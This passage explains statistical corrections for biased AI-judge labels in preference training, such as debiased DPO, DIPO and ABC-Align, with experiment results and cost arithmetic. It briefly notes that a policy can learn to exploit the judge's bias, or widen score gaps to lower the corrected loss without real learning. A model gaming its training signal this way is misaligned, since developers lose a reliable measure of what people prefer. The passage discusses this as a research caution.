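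The correction also changes which mistakes matter most, because the developer can subtract the bias, leaving only the scatter around it. If all the disagreements in the example had favoured bulleted answers, the second term of the variance would have been 0.00040, compared with 0.00050 if they had split evenly.

This arithmetic is for an average, such as a win rate, and may not apply to training a policy. A policy can do well despite some bias in its labels, as Google's summarizer did, or it can learn to exploit the bias and make it worse.

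### The same subtraction in the DPO loss

For debiased DPO, Xia's team replaces the shares with training losses. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for one pair under a given label. The corrected loss is

average of L(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs
− average of w × [L(AI label) − L(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs

The first average is the ordinary training loss on AI labels, and it covers most of the data. The second uses pairs with both human and AI labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. The weight w adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different source. It is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in the pair. Each ratio is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled pairs would write the answer, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would. So w is 4 if the model is twice as likely as the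 source to write each answer, and 1 if both sets came from the same model.

When the judge and the person agree, the two losses in the bracket cancel. Suppose instead that the judge prefers answer A, the person prefers B, and g is the policy's score gap in favour of A, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The bracket is then

−log σ(g) + log σ(−g) = −g

Subtracting this term adds g to the loss, so training lowers g and moves the model towards the person's choice. With 400 human labels and 20% disagreement, the correction comes entirely from the 80 pairs where the person and the AI disagree.

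The ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, but the correction keeps falling at the same rate. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening those 80 gaps, without learning anything that applies to other pairs. The theory avoids this by assuming rewards are bounded, and in the experiments each policy trained for only one pass through the data.

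The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's. At each step, the policy generates new answers and the judge compares them with the reference model's. The algorithm then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, an average that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to generate.

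### Tests with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering single questions from Anthropic's dialogue data. They gave each judge a known bias. The review judge chose whichever answer came first when the scores were close, the summary judge favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue judge favoured text it was likely to generate itself. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs.

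The target labels also came from models instead of people. A sentiment classifier labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue. By default, a fifth of the training pairs had target labels. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters for reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks.

The table gives win rates against the SFT model for reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks. In the "mixed" columns, training treated AI and target labels as equally reliable.

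| Task and final judge | DPO, mixed | Debiased DPO | DPO, all target labels | Online IPO, mixed | DIPO | DIPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
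| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% | 57.6% |

Debiased DPO beat mixed training every time and closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed training and training on target labels alone. The dialogue gains are small relative to the 1.9-point margin of error on each figure, and each result comes from a single training run. GPT-6 Luna's scores are more independent than Haiku's, because Haiku also made the target labels, while GPT-6 Luna had no part in the training.

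DIPO+ adds a term computed only from the target labels. It did much better than plain DIPO, but the team points out that the extra term also halves the effective strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some of the improvement may come from that weaker penalty.

The most useful test for a developer on a budget varied the share of target labels in a pool of 14,764 summary prompts. With 10% target labels, debiased DPO scored 73.4% with Haiku and 72.5% with GPT-6 Luna. Mixed DPO needed 30% target labels to reach 72.5% and 72.9% respectively. So 1,476 target labels with the correction did about as well as 4,429 without it, which would save roughly $3,000 at $1 a label. With 5% target labels, the correction gained 2.4 points with Haiku but only 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna.

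The results do not include a policy trained only on the target-labelled fifth. That comparison matters because the judges were weak. By the formula for an evenly split average, adding unlimited labels from a judge with 63% agreement would improve precision only as much as making the human sample about 7% larger. Some of the benefit credited to the correction may therefore come from reducing the influence of bad AI labels, which a developer could also do by leaving the AI labels out.

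### Real human labels, with images

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real human labels, though for image generators, in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They used 1,250 image pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. They scored the results with PickScore, a reward model for images.

| Training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore |
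|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, mixed | 21.71 |
| The same labels, with the correction | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 |

Adding the AI labels without a correction gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, the model matched one trained on four times as many human labels. On SDXL, a larger image generator, adding the uncorrected labels helped a little, and correcting them helped more.

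About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the mixed one 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% for visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time overall. The correction helped, but these raters still saw a gap between the corrected model and the one trained on human labels, which the PickScore results had suggested was fully closed.

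The gain was much smaller on a second dataset, where the AI labels agreed with people on about 93% of pairs, compared with 83% on the first. PickScore rose by 0.02 to 0.03 over mixed training, compared with about 0.2 on the first dataset. After the correction, training with labels from CLIP, an older image model, worked nearly as well as training with Qwen's, even though CLIP's labels matched people's only 50% of the time. Labels with that accuracy carry little information about people's preferences, so part of the improvement probably comes from the extra weight that the correction gives to human labels.

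### Removing only part of the bias

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether training should aim for an unbiased correction at all. They show that under such a correction, the size of the human sample sets a minimum variance for each training update, and adding AI labels cannot lower it. In the bullet-point example, the equivalent minimum is 0.00040.

If the judge's bias is small, removing all of it adds more noise than it is worth. With plentiful AI labels, the best share of the bias to remove is

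bias² / (bias² + variance floor)

For a bias of 10 points, the best share of the correction to apply is 0.01 / 0.0104, or 96%. For a bias of one point, with the same floor, it is 20%. Applying 20% leaves 0.8 points of bias, but the estimate's typical error is 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 under the full correction.

A developer doesn't know the bias in advance. Estimating it from the 400 double-labelled pairs gives a standard error of 2.2 points, too large to distinguish a bias of one point from none or from three. Frankel and colleagues estimate the right share during training. On language models of up to 3 billion parameters, they report better results than unbiased methods when human labels are scarce.

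### When comparisons cannot give the answer

So far the aim has been to learn what people prefer, but sometimes a developer wants to measure something that preferences indicate only indirectly, such as how many answers are correct. For example, people preferred answers from the Tencent policy trained on GPT-3.5's labels more often, although fewer of those answers were satisfactory.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to split a budget in such cases. Two AI models each guess the true answer. For one unit of money, a person says which guess is closer. For a higher price, the person supplies the true answer, which also settles which guess was closer. When the developer picks items at random, some of the money should go to preferences if

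price of a true answer / price of a preference > information from a true answer / information from a preference

where information means what each adds to the two AI guesses. If a true answer adds five times as much as a preference, preferences are worth buying once a true answer costs more than five times as much.

True answers remain necessary whenever they contain information that the preferences lack. As the share of true answers in the data approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. An estimate from preferences alone can therefore be inconsistent, meaning it may not approach the right value however much data the developer collects. Suppose two models rate a message's politeness at 12 and 14 out of 25, and a person says 12 is closer. The true score could be 12 or 3, and asking more people which rating is closer would not show which.

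Dong's team's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, uses a first batch of true answers to estimate how informative each kind of label is, then decides which items should get which kind. The team tested it on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". At the same cost, it gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true answers, and the intervals still contained the right value about as often as they should. But the team calculated the preferences from the human scores, so they contained none of the mistakes real annotators would make.

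### What the human sample has to represent

The correction assumes that the double-labelled pairs resemble the rest of the data. This assumption fails if a developer sends people only the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. If the judge's figure is 30 points too high on those pairs but 10 points too high overall, an overall figure of 70% gets corrected to 40% instead of 60%. The sample is still usable if the developer recorded each pair's chance of selection, because the pairs can then be reweighted. A pair with ten times the usual chance gets a tenth of the usual weight.

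The correction is reliable only if the judge was not trained on the human labels used to correct it. A judge that has memorised those labels will agree with nearly all of them, so its measured bias will be close to zero however biased it is on other pairs. Pham and colleagues saw a sign of this when an image model labelled pairs for its own training after learning from the same human labels. The correction raised its PickScore by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when Qwen labelled the pairs.

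If the human-labelled answers came from another source, the developer also needs to know how likely that source was to write them. The developer can calculate these probabilities for its own models but must estimate them for text by people or closed models. Xia's team trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and converted its output into weights. Mistakes in the weights matter less when the judge usually agrees with people, because the weights apply only to disagreements. With exact weights, the correction works even if the judge stays biased.

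In practice, the team limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 because a few huge weights can make training unstable. A pair that should have had a weight of 4 got 1.25. Using these weights instead of setting them all to 1 raised debiased DPO's win rate on summaries from 74.0% to 74.6%, well within the margin of error. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the method works with human labels from a very different source.

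### What happens as the policy moves

Debiased DPO corrects the loss on a fixed set of pairs. Once the policy produces answers unlike any in that set, there are no human labels to identify the judge's errors on them. DIPO reweights the human-labelled pairs to account for changes in the policy, but it can run out of relevant pairs.

Suppose 4 of 400 human-labelled pairs contain an unusual kind of answer, and the policy shifts until half of the relevant comparisons contain it. Those four pairs should then get a weight of 50 each and the other 396 about 0.5 each. A standard measure of how many equally weighted labels a weighted sample is worth is

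(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 400² / 10,101 ≈ 16

The 400 human labels now give about as much information as 16 would, and half of the correction depends on four people's choices. Limiting the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 keeps the correction stable, but the four pairs then have 1.6% of the total weight instead of half, so the correction mostly describes answers that the policy no longer produces. If no human-labelled pair contained the new kind of answer, reweighting could not help. In Xia's summary experiment, widening the limits to between 0.7 and 1.43 lowered the win rates of both DIPO and DIPO+, so looser limits did not help there.

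For reinforcement learning, *ABC-Align* instead has a trusted source and the AI judge both score the policy's newest answers to some of the prompts at each step, so the correction always reflects the policy's current output. The trusted source can be people or a reward model trained on human labels. Using people would be slow, and 400 new labels at each of 1,000 steps would cost $400,000 at $1 each. A reward model is much cheaper but, like the original human sample, becomes less reliable as the policy changes. A developer could compromise by collecting 400 new human labels at each of ten points during training, for $4,000 in total, and using each batch until the next.
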